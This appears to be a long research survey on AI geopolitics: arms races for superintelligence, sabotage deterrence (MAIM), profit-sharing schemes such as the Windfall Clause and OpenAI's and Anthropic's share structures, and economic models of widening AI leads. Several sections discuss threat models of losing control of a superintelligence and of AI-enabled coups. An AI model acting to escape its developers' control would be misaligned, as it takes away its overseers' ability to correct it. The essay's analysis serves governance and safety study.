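Slow economic growth today is weak evidence against dominance, because those who predict dominance also expect slow growth for as long as people have to do the tasks AI can't do. Better benchmark scores do little to support their prediction, since sceptics can accept any score and still question what it changes. Observations of the steps between a model and its effects are more informative.

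The sceptics' case would be stronger if AI took over nearly all research but economic growth stayed close to 2% because construction, testing and approval limited it. Their case would also be stronger if a country with second-best models matched the leader's productivity by using them more widely, or if an army with better AI repeatedly failed to defeat one with more drones.

The case that a lead in AI would become dominance would be strengthened most if bottlenecks in production and adoption disappeared. Factories that build and repair their own robots with hardly any staff would be an early sign, especially if they were concentrated in one country and its economy began to grow several times as fast as its rivals'. A military sign would be a sharp fall in the time it takes to get from a laboratory result to a working weapon in the hands of ordinary units. If that time fell from years to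 weeks for the leader but not for its rivals, the sceptics' argument that adoption is slow would be much weaker, even if the leader's models were only a few months ahead.

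## The view that racing for dominance defeats its own purpose

A government that expects the first owner of a superintelligence to dominate the world could still have good reason not to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue this in *The Manhattan Trap* by adopting the racers' assumptions, without defending them, and working out what else follows. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme like the one that built the first atomic bombs.

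### What racers have to assume

Katzke and Futerman find two assumptions behind the case for racing:

- Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but concerns armed force only.
- States are reasonably rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival.

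The first assumption holds only if capabilities jump very quickly, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The case for racing depends on the second assumption because if China didn't understand the stakes, it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no rival to beat.

If both assumptions are true, a racing state has to avoid war with its rival, then avoid losing control of its own AI, and finally avoid a dangerous concentration of power at home.

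### War with a threatened rival

China's nuclear weapons protect it even from a stronger United States, which could lose cities in a war it won. If a superintelligence could take that protection away, China or Russia would have a strong reason to stop the United States from finishing one. Attacking the project could set off a nuclear war, but Katzke and Futerman think a threatened state might still choose a limited attack, hoping the fighting stayed limited, over permanent insecurity. It would have to act before the superintelligence existed, since by assumption nothing would work afterward.

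Supporters of an American lead have given Beijing grounds for alarm. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei's hope that "robust military superiority" could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved. They also cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. War games mostly show what the players find plausible, so this is weak evidence of how governments would act.

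Better security at the AI project wouldn't solve the problem. The United States can't get a decisive lead if China keeps pace by stealing the research, but preventing the theft gives China more reason to attack. The United States could try to hide the whole project, but its enormous data centres, their power supply and the movements of well-known researchers would be hard to conceal.

China might also decide against war because it thought it had a good chance of winning the race. This seems the most realistic way to avoid a war, but it requires a race so close that neither side can spare time for safety. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety would then be impossible.

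### Losing control of the AI

Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of losing control of a superintelligence is greater if the racers are right that it would bring dominance, though they take no position on how likely loss of control is. An AI that can overwhelm every foreign army could presumably overwhelm the army of the country that built it. A decisive advantage also requires a sudden jump in capability, which would leave little time to adapt methods of control. Methods that work on one generation of AI may fail on a much more capable one.

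*Against racing to AGI* argues that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Racers can reply that better AI also speeds up safety research, since it gives researchers more realistic systems to study and can do some of the work itself. That may well be true, but much safety research consists of finding out whether a system is dangerous, and such a finding helps only if the developer can stop, which a state committed to coming first may be unable to do.

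Katzke and Futerman think a racer is less likely to succeed by building up dominance gradually, perhaps through America's much larger stock of AI chips, because a rival that could see itself losing would have time to attack, interfere or copy the technology. Moving faster would give the rival less time, but it would also make the racer more likely to lose control of its systems, since it would have less chance to check each one along the way.

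The slow route may be safer than claimed. Declining powers don't always fight. Britain, for example, let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war. But Britain did not expect to take orders from Washington afterwards, whereas Chinese leaders who believed in a decisive strategic advantage would expect to.

### Concentrated power at home

Even if the United States avoids a war and keeps control of its superintelligence, the few people who command it, in a company or in the security services, could use it to stage a coup. They would have the same kind of advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. A race makes a coup more likely because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, leaving Congress and the public little chance to set limits.

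The argument is strong against people who want America to win for the sake of democracy, but weaker against a dictator, who may regard concentrated power as a benefit. Even a dictator, though, has to worry about what the head of the project might do.

### Disabling a project before submitting to it

The war that Katzke and Futerman fear would probably begin with an attack on the leader's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten such attacks. They argue that any great power would try to disable a rival's project before the rival could turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, using covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and military strikes as a last resort. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. If every power expects its rivals to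 disable any bid for superintelligence, none has much to gain from making one.

The nuclear comparison is loose because nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM is supposed to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, liken MAIM to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. They want states to make clear what they won't tolerate, above all AI research without human involvement, and to escalate in small steps. They hope that states able to damage each other's projects will come to accept inspections and eventually enforceable agreements.

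Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI deterrence differs from nuclear deterrence, partly because retaliation would be less reliable and the victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody identifies the saboteur.

They have more trouble with an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, but it would lose roughly the same if it carried on and was attacked, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still slow the project, push it away from the riskiest methods and expose its government's intentions. That is a weaker claim than saying threats would keep every state from trying. The threat would probably deter better if a state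 that stopped got something a sabotaged state wouldn't, such as a matching halt by its rival.

The scheme could also fail if AI advances too quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, argues that the scheme depends on a level of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before anyone reaches superintelligence. Abecassis thinks automated research might take AI from that level to superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put this at months to years.

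*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of war as high both under a national project aimed at American dominance and in a world where governments threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. It rates the risk as low under an internationally agreed halt. It also points out that sabotage threats would work only if security at AI projects were good enough to keep the technology from terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to see in and do damage.

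If sabotage can't reliably stop an AGI project, a frightened rival may attack sooner or harder, so the state racing to build AGI is no safer.

### How likely is it that threats would work?

Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises and gives a probability for each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the threatened state, though the roles could be reversed.

Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Chinese intelligence will be watching American labs closely, and an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would leave time to notice it. But Chinese leaders may not conclude that their power is at risk. Delaney thinks doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in America. Spies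 can also judge how good a lab's models are much more easily than how those models will affect the balance of power. And some leaders may trust their nuclear weapons to protect them whatever happens.

If China expects this, Delaney gives about a 60% chance that it would attack American AI development hard enough to delay it by at least six months. The main reason for doubt is fear of escalation. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and an attack on American soil could start one. China might also choose to rely on copying American advances. If the United States expanded its projects gradually, China might never see an obvious moment to act.

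The last premise is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war, and Delaney again puts the probability at about 60%. The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and China might offer to limit its own AI in return. However, an American president might not believe the threats, since China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action. Backing down could also look weak, and the United States might think it could protect its data centres well enough to continue.

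Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney presents this as the chance that threats and attacks slow AI development by at least six months. But the second premise already includes a six-month delay, so the first two alone imply a 42% chance of that delay. The 25% is better read as the chance that the United States backs down. The rest of the 42%, about 17%, is the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which is the most direct route to a major war.

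These are one researcher's guesses, and he notes that they depend on one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. Still, a government that accepted them would expect a nearly even chance of serious sabotage if it entered the race.

For Delaney, a world of sabotage threats could be better or worse than an unobstructed American race, depending on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without extra time, and how much worse it would be to share the future with China than to have America dominate it.

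### Losing the race or blundering into war

Rendall and colleagues warn of three dangers: losing the race, triggering a war, and losing control of AI. At most one state can win, and it might not be the United States. By treating China as a competitor for superintelligence, Washington could create the competitor that beats it. Katzke and Futerman say much less about the danger of losing the race.

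Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would deliberately attack a rival's project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. After all, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

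People who hold this view also worry about blunders. Analysts can count missiles and planes, but AI capability is hard to measure, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. One side might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. Automated weapons would leave less time to think, and a state that was falling behind might let machines decide whether to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A war could start this way even if nobody was close to a decisive strategic advantage.

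The risk of losing control grows with the number of competitors, because a single careless one could cause a catastrophe for everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that governments would knowingly accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as preferring "the slavery of the Nazis" to a chance of ending humanity.

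Aschenbrenner would say that this is why America needs a healthy lead. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that the American government would then use its lead to work on safety.

### If only one side holds back

Advocates of racing have a strong reply to these arguments. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, China wins the prize and most of the dangers remain.

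*Against racing to AGI* uses illustrative scores to show why two states might race. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, they end up worse off than if neither had.

Katzke and Futerman think states that race misjudge the payoffs. If a state that races alone still risks a war, a runaway AI and a coup, winning may be worse for it than no race. In their model, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They call this a trust dilemma because each state wants to race only if it expects the other to.

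Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. The final scores in *Against racing to AGI* are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which raise the threshold to one in three. The exact numbers mean little, but in both cases inspections could be far from perfect and still give both sides enough confidence to hold back.

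This argument depends on states preferring mutual restraint to winning alone. Katzke and Futerman can assume this preference because the states they describe care mainly about survival. An ambitious state may prefer to win alone, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors could catch such a state cheating but couldn't remove its reason to cheat, so an agreement would also need serious penalties.

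Even a state that only wants to survive might race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it regards as equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement with good inspections could reverse the decision by cutting the 20% to, say, 5%. A large enough risk of war could also reverse it. If going ahead carried an additional 15% chance of a ruinous war beforehand, the total risk would be 23.5%, and holding back would be safer even without an agreement.

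*Against racing to AGI* argues that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to join in. It takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as finding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". But a secret Chinese project would leave few public traces, so this finding is unlikely to reassure racers much.

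Much therefore depends on verification. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that other countries could easily observe. They also propose outside auditors, whistleblower protections and monitoring built into the chips. Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to create trust also reveal military secrets. This is less of a problem when the weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and the economy doesn't depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence meets both conditions, though AI in general doesn't.

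It is less clear that superintelligence passes the first test. A company can use the same data centre to serve its customers and to train its next model, and the coding agents it sells can also help with AI research. Inspectors would have to find out what each data centre was doing, not just where it was. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement based on monitoring big data centres might therefore provide safety only for some years.

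Even without an agreement, a state that discovers a better method of alignment has a reason to share it with its rivals, because no state wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The parallel is imperfect because an AI that reliably does what its government wants is also a better weapon, while a lock doesn't make a warhead more destructive.

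## The view that the gains from AGI are large enough to share

A state has less reason to break an agreement to hold back if coming second would still make it rich. If AGI multiplied the world's wealth many times over, the winner could afford to make every loser far better off than it is today. Some people therefore think that a reliable promise to share could make the race less intense, even between rivals who don't like each other.

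### Why a secure share can beat a gamble for everything

In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler asked what would happen to rivalry if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. The title plays on the economists' idea of a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off.

Suppose two countries each own half of the world's resources. If the total never grows, each can gain only what the other loses. If it grows by 50%, both can gain, but if one country takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it started with, a loss worth fighting to prevent. If the total grows a thousandfold, a country left with only 10% still has 200 times as much as before.

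The country with 90% would be richer still, but Drexler thinks the extra wealth would matter much less to it than the first large gain. He models these diminishing returns by setting utility, or how much a party values its wealth, equal to the logarithm of that wealth. Increasing wealth from 1 to 10 then adds as much utility as increasing it from 100 to 1,000.

Take a country whose present wealth is 1. It can have 500 for certain, or it can gamble on an even chance of getting 1,000 or staying at 1. The gamble is very slightly better in money, at 500.5 on average. With logarithms to base 10, the utilities are:

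- **Secure half:** log 500 ≈ 2.7
- **Gamble:** 0.5 × log 1,000 + 0.5 × log 1 = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5

The gamble is only as good as a guaranteed wealth of about 32. Half the prize provides 90% of the utility of the whole, so the country would need about a 90% chance of winning to justify the gamble. If the whole prize were 4 and the guaranteed half 2, a 50% chance would be enough.

Drexler adds that a party trying to take everything would provoke resistance, so failure could leave it much worse off than it is today. If a failed attempt led to a war that left the country with a tenth of its present wealth, its chance of winning would have to be above 92% for the attempt to be worthwhile.

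The logarithm supports less of Drexler's argument than it may seem to. Having 90% of the total instead of 50% adds the same amount of utility whether or not the total has grown. Growth does change how much a country loses if it gambles and fails. Drexler discusses a similar difficulty in a later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He replies that a person living on $100,000 a year would care much more about getting $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. This is probably true of personal spending, but a government may care a lot about having nine times its rival's budget, however large both are.

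The argument also depends on leaders foreseeing the whole expansion. If they expect growth of only a few percent a year, they will keep fighting over this year's share. The argument further requires that each country's share be secure. Drexler hopes that better defensive technology could protect poorer countries from richer ones, but he leaves the details to future work and concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

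He gives the example of the South China Sea, where he expects that fighting over resources would look absurd in a future of great abundance. That may be right about the fish and the gas, but China and its neighbours also disagree about who may build bases there and whose navy may sail where, and a thousandfold increase in wealth wouldn't settle those disputes.

### Cash from a windfall

Companies can most easily promise to share the gains from AGI before anyone knows who will win. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose that AI companies commit early to donating part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. The obligation works like income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. The thresholds are set as percentages of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

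| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Portion the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is about $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

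Signing would cost far less than that on average. For a company with a 1% chance of ever earning such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in today's terms at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Companies might even gain by signing. In the mathematical model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), they often do, and they sign more often when the competition is more dangerous.

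Under the clause, a company shares only cash. It keeps its models, its chips, its shares and the votes attached to them, and it decides what its AI does. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could avoid paying through loopholes or creative accounting, or by breaking the contract. For a race between states, the more important gap is that the clause applies to profits, and a government that used AGI to dominate its rivals might never earn any.

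### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI (2019) did something similar when it set up a company that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Anything above the caps would go to the original nonprofit, whose board also controlled the company.

In October 2025 OpenAI dropped this arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everybody now holds ordinary shares that rise in value with the company. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also keeps access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032.

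The cap would have given the nonprofit much more in the case Drexler has in mind, but the new system gives it more if AI is merely a very good business. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all under a 100-fold cap, so that they could take out at most $1 trillion. If the company paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap, but $260 billion from a 26% stake. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from the stake, plus whatever the extra shares brought. Taylor (2025), OpenAI's chair, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives".

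OpenAI promised to cap its investors' returns when returns large enough to reach the cap seemed remote, and replaced the cap when the company was worth about $500 billion. This is discouraging for similar promises, because a company that had signed the Windfall Clause might also try to renegotiate as payment approached.

An organization can also own a share of the gains without distributing much of it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million, or about one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. The Foundation had held the shares for only two months by then, and it has committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks, so its grants should grow relative to its holdings.

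Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of share gives the OpenAI Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. The Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the directors. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company than the Foundation does but has no such power.

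### Access to models and computing power

Cash may not reassure a country that fears depending on foreign AI for its hospitals, factories and army. Dennis, Manning and colleagues therefore consider sharing AI systems and the resources to build them, as well as the proceeds, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025). They think a credible offer could persuade a country to invest less in its own AI and take the shared benefits, because it would be less badly off if it lost the race.

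How much the developer gives up depends on the form of the offer. If it lets foreigners use a model over the internet, it keeps the model and can cut them off, but it can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download. Similarly, a provider of computing power can withdraw cloud credits at any time but would find it hard to recover chips from another country's data centre. Dennis and colleagues also describe a shared pool of computing power, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, in which several states would pay for the machines and agree on who may use them.

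*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies the same choice to a partnership of allied governments and companies led by the United States. Users in member countries could reach the partnership's model through a central service, or the partnership could give the model to a licensed organisation in each country to adapt and run as its own service. A member with its own copy would be much less exposed if the US government changed its mind.

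The offers that would most reassure a rival are also the most dangerous to make. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, and so draws the follower into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Benefits that the leader can withdraw avoid this problem, but the leader can then use the threat of withdrawal as blackmail. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around such benefits could end up more vulnerable than if it had never received them.

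Recent proposals still cover both money and resources. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends AI development funds run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. It also calls for countries to agree on coordinated management of computing power, data, algorithms and chips. The funds would not limit developers' power, but coordinated management could if the countries with the most chips ever agreed to binding rules.

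### Shares and votes for rivals

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes letting people and governments all over the world buy shares in one or more AGI companies, so that rivals could own part of the winner. China, for example, could own part of an American company, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Bostrom calls the idea basically the status quo, since many companies involved in AI already sell shares to foreigners. He doesn't hold it with great conviction.

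Bostrom wants the share to be secure as well as large. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company would put some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its promise. Rich and powerful people in many countries would own shares, which would give them a personal reason to defend everybody's property rights. Chinese leaders might still distrust these protections, because Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

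He also argues that open investment is fairer than a national project. An American government project would exclude about 96% of the world's people, even if every American had an equal stake. He puts the Gini coefficient of such a project at about 0.96 and that of worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 is perfect equality and values near 1 mean that very few people own everything. Both are extremely unequal, and the second figure assumes that influence follows wealth.

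Sharing the profits may not mean sharing control, because Bostrom allows for shares with different voting rights. In his example, Class A shares carry one vote, Class B shares carry 10 and Class C shares carry 1,000, and all three receive profits. Anyone could buy Class A shares, but the company could reserve Class C for its founders and other key parties. Suppose the company had 100 shares, 99 of them Class A and one Class C. The holder of the Class C share would get 1% of the profits and 91% of the votes. If China owned 20 of the Class A shares, it would get a fifth of the profits and less than 2% of the votes.

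Even a large block of votes would give China only limited control. The company would choose what to build, whom to sell it to and on what terms. The American government could forbid a product, stop the development of more advanced models or restrict sales abroad, and shareholders could not outvote it. Bostrom accepts that rivals able to build AGI may therefore continue their own projects, though perhaps less urgently. He thinks they might step back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe. He also notes that many people have positional preferences, which no quantity of resources can satisfy.

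Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 shows how completely a company can separate money from votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the shares on sale carry a right to profits but together can never hold more than 49.9% of the votes. A single share, held by a company the seven founders own, carries the other 50.1% and no right to profits. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, and they could do so without losing that vote. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses four of the seven directors.

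Anthropic has reasons for this structure, since investors with more votes might push it to take more risks. But a foreign government that bought its shares would be buying income rather than control. These schemes can divide the money from AGI among almost any number of people, but it is unclear whether any of them could give a country that lost the race a real say in what the winner's AI does to it.

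## Would a lead in AI last and widen?

A country that lost the race to AGI would depend much less on the winner's promises if it could catch up within a few years. People who expect it to catch up point to copying and trade, which have eroded most technological leads. Others think AGI would let the leader pull away faster than rivals could copy its advances.

### RAND's model of a widening lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, presents a mathematical model that can produce either outcome. The model tracks four gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is, how widely they deploy it, how much hardware they have to run it on, and how much other capital they have, such as factories. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the two sides are equal. The gaps in technology, deployment and capital determine the gap in income.

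Each gap widens the others. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware, and more hardware allows still wider use. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's technology, learns to deploy it and builds its own hardware.

As long as hardware is plentiful, two equations determine whether the lead grows. If x is the technology gap and z is the deployment gap, then once the leader's initial head start is over,

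change in x per year = a·x + b·z

change in z per year = c·x + d·z

Here b is how much the AI improves through deployment, and c is how strongly better AI encourages deployment. Because deployment gaps tend to close, d is negative. The sign of a matters most. It is positive if better AI helps the leader's research more than copying helps the follower, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. If copying helps more, a is negative and a technology gap shrinks by itself.

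The lead fades if a + d is negative and a × d is greater than b × c. Suppose a and d are both −0.2, and both gaps start at 1. If b and c are 0.1, each gap initially changes by −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1 a year, so the lead fades. If b and c are 0.3, each gap initially grows by 0.1 a year, even though the follower is copying just as fast. A country could therefore pull away without an intelligence explosion. With an intelligence explosion, the lead always widens in this model, because a × d is then negative and can't exceed b × c.

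A shortage of hardware holds the leader back at first, but because the leader is richer, it can buy more hardware, so the shortage can later protect its lead. Suppose the technology and hardware gaps would each shrink at 0.2 a year if left alone. If the leader's extra income feeds into hardware at a rate of 0.05, the lead widens only if b is above 0.6. At a rate of 0.1, which Sytsma compares to wartime mobilisation, that threshold falls to 0.2. Slow investment in other kinds of capital delays the widening but can't prevent it.

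### How often the lead became dominance

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader started with extra advantages that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years.

The lead faded in about 21% of the runs. In another 28%, it widened slowly, and by year 20 the leader was on average about 30% richer than the follower. In the remaining 51%, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. A longer head start barely affected how often the lead faded, but it made extreme gaps more common. When capital adjusted quickly, a hundredfold gap emerged in 46% of runs with a 3-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month one.

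Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. In 80 others, the leader pulled away by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the remaining two it did so through deployment and learning alone.

These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew *a* evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, and so assumed an intelligence explosion in about five-eighths of the runs. Roughly 78% of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the rest. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 10% chance but accepted Sytsma's other ranges would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at only about 13%. The upper limit of 0.5 is also uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would stay out of its rival's reach.

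Sytsma also let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. If the follower restricted the leader's chips and supply chains as strongly as the model allowed, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Acting much earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets was far less effective, preventing 19% of hundredfold gaps without an intelligence explosion and under 1% with one.

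The results without an intelligence explosion come from only about 80 runs. Sytsma also doesn't ask how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could cut off the leader's chips. The United States can restrict China's supply because it and its allies control much of the supply chain, but most followers would have no such control over the leader's supply.

The model assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work, works reliably and never escapes its owners' control. If production still needed people, the feedback through deployment would be weaker, but that wouldn't necessarily save the follower. Sytsma also keeps the strength of copying constant, although a follower that is far behind has much more to copy. He notes that if copying strengthened as the gap grew, the gap would tend to become very large rather than grow endlessly.

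### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Sytsma leaves out trade in goods and services between the two sides. Tom Davidson of Forethought made it central to his 2025 essay on whether one country could outgrow all the others.

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. If one economy is 1.2 times as large as another and both grow at 3% a year, it will still be 1.2 times as large in a century. Davidson expects AGI to change this, because a country could then turn its output into more labour by building chips and robots. That labour would produce more output, which could be used to build still more chips and robots, so growth would keep getting faster and the larger economy would grow fastest.

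For example, suppose each country's output is 1/(T − t), where t is the year and T is 10 for the leader and 12 for the follower.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.083 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.48 | 21 |

At the start, the leader grows at 10% a year and the follower at about 8%. By year 9, they are growing at 100% and 33%, though the follower still reaches every level of output exactly two years after the leader. The formula makes the leader's output infinite in year 10, so physical limits would have to break the pattern before then. But the gap in output could become overwhelming well before growth reached those limits.

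Trade weakens this argument. Countries that trade freely share the inputs to growth, so their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States above half, and together with its allies it already produces more than that.

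No country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still be on course to outgrow the others, and it could reduce the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually. It might also threaten to withdraw in order to get trade deals that preserved its lead.

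Davidson finds copying a much stronger objection. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so getting the most out of American AI would mean using it largely abroad. American AI systems might show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. This fits Ding's argument that a country's rise depends more on spreading a technology than on inventing it.

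To stop the spread, Washington would have to ban its own companies from making very profitable sales, and they might lose customers to China. Davidson thinks it would probably try only as part of an alliance against authoritarian countries, building on today's export controls, or if a small group had seized power. The allies might worry about the precedent, since 51% of the world could outgrow the other 49% and then split again in the same way. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the alliance together.

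Even a country that outgrew the rest might not stay ahead, because it would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and the others could then catch up. Davidson suggests that it could make its lead permanent by being the first to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

### Hoarding ideas

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from history that dominance doesn't require a sudden leap in AI. He thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of its rivals could probably have dominated them. If AI sped up progress 10 to 100 times, a lead of 3 years to about 4 months would be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

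Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a serious mistake in this argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world discovers 100 important ideas a year and one company has 300 that nobody else has, so it is three years ahead. If everybody's research becomes ten times as fast, the others need less than four months to discover 300 ideas. To stay three years ahead, which would be worth 30 years at the old pace, the company would need a lead of 3,000 ideas, and the speedup brings it no closer to that.

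The company can get closer only if it makes a large share of the discoveries itself and keeps them secret. If 90% of its new ideas come from public research that rivals can also use, its lead in time shrinks sharply as progress speeds up. In the growth example, the lead stays at two years because each country relies entirely on its own output. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

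Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that keeping ideas secret is expensive, because a company that sells its technology can spend the proceeds on chips and more research. He argued that a company that keeps its technology to itself will fall behind unless it is already a large part of the world economy. Kokotajlo replied that investors sometimes fund unprofitable projects for years, and that a government could pay for a secret project by taxing everyone else's growth.

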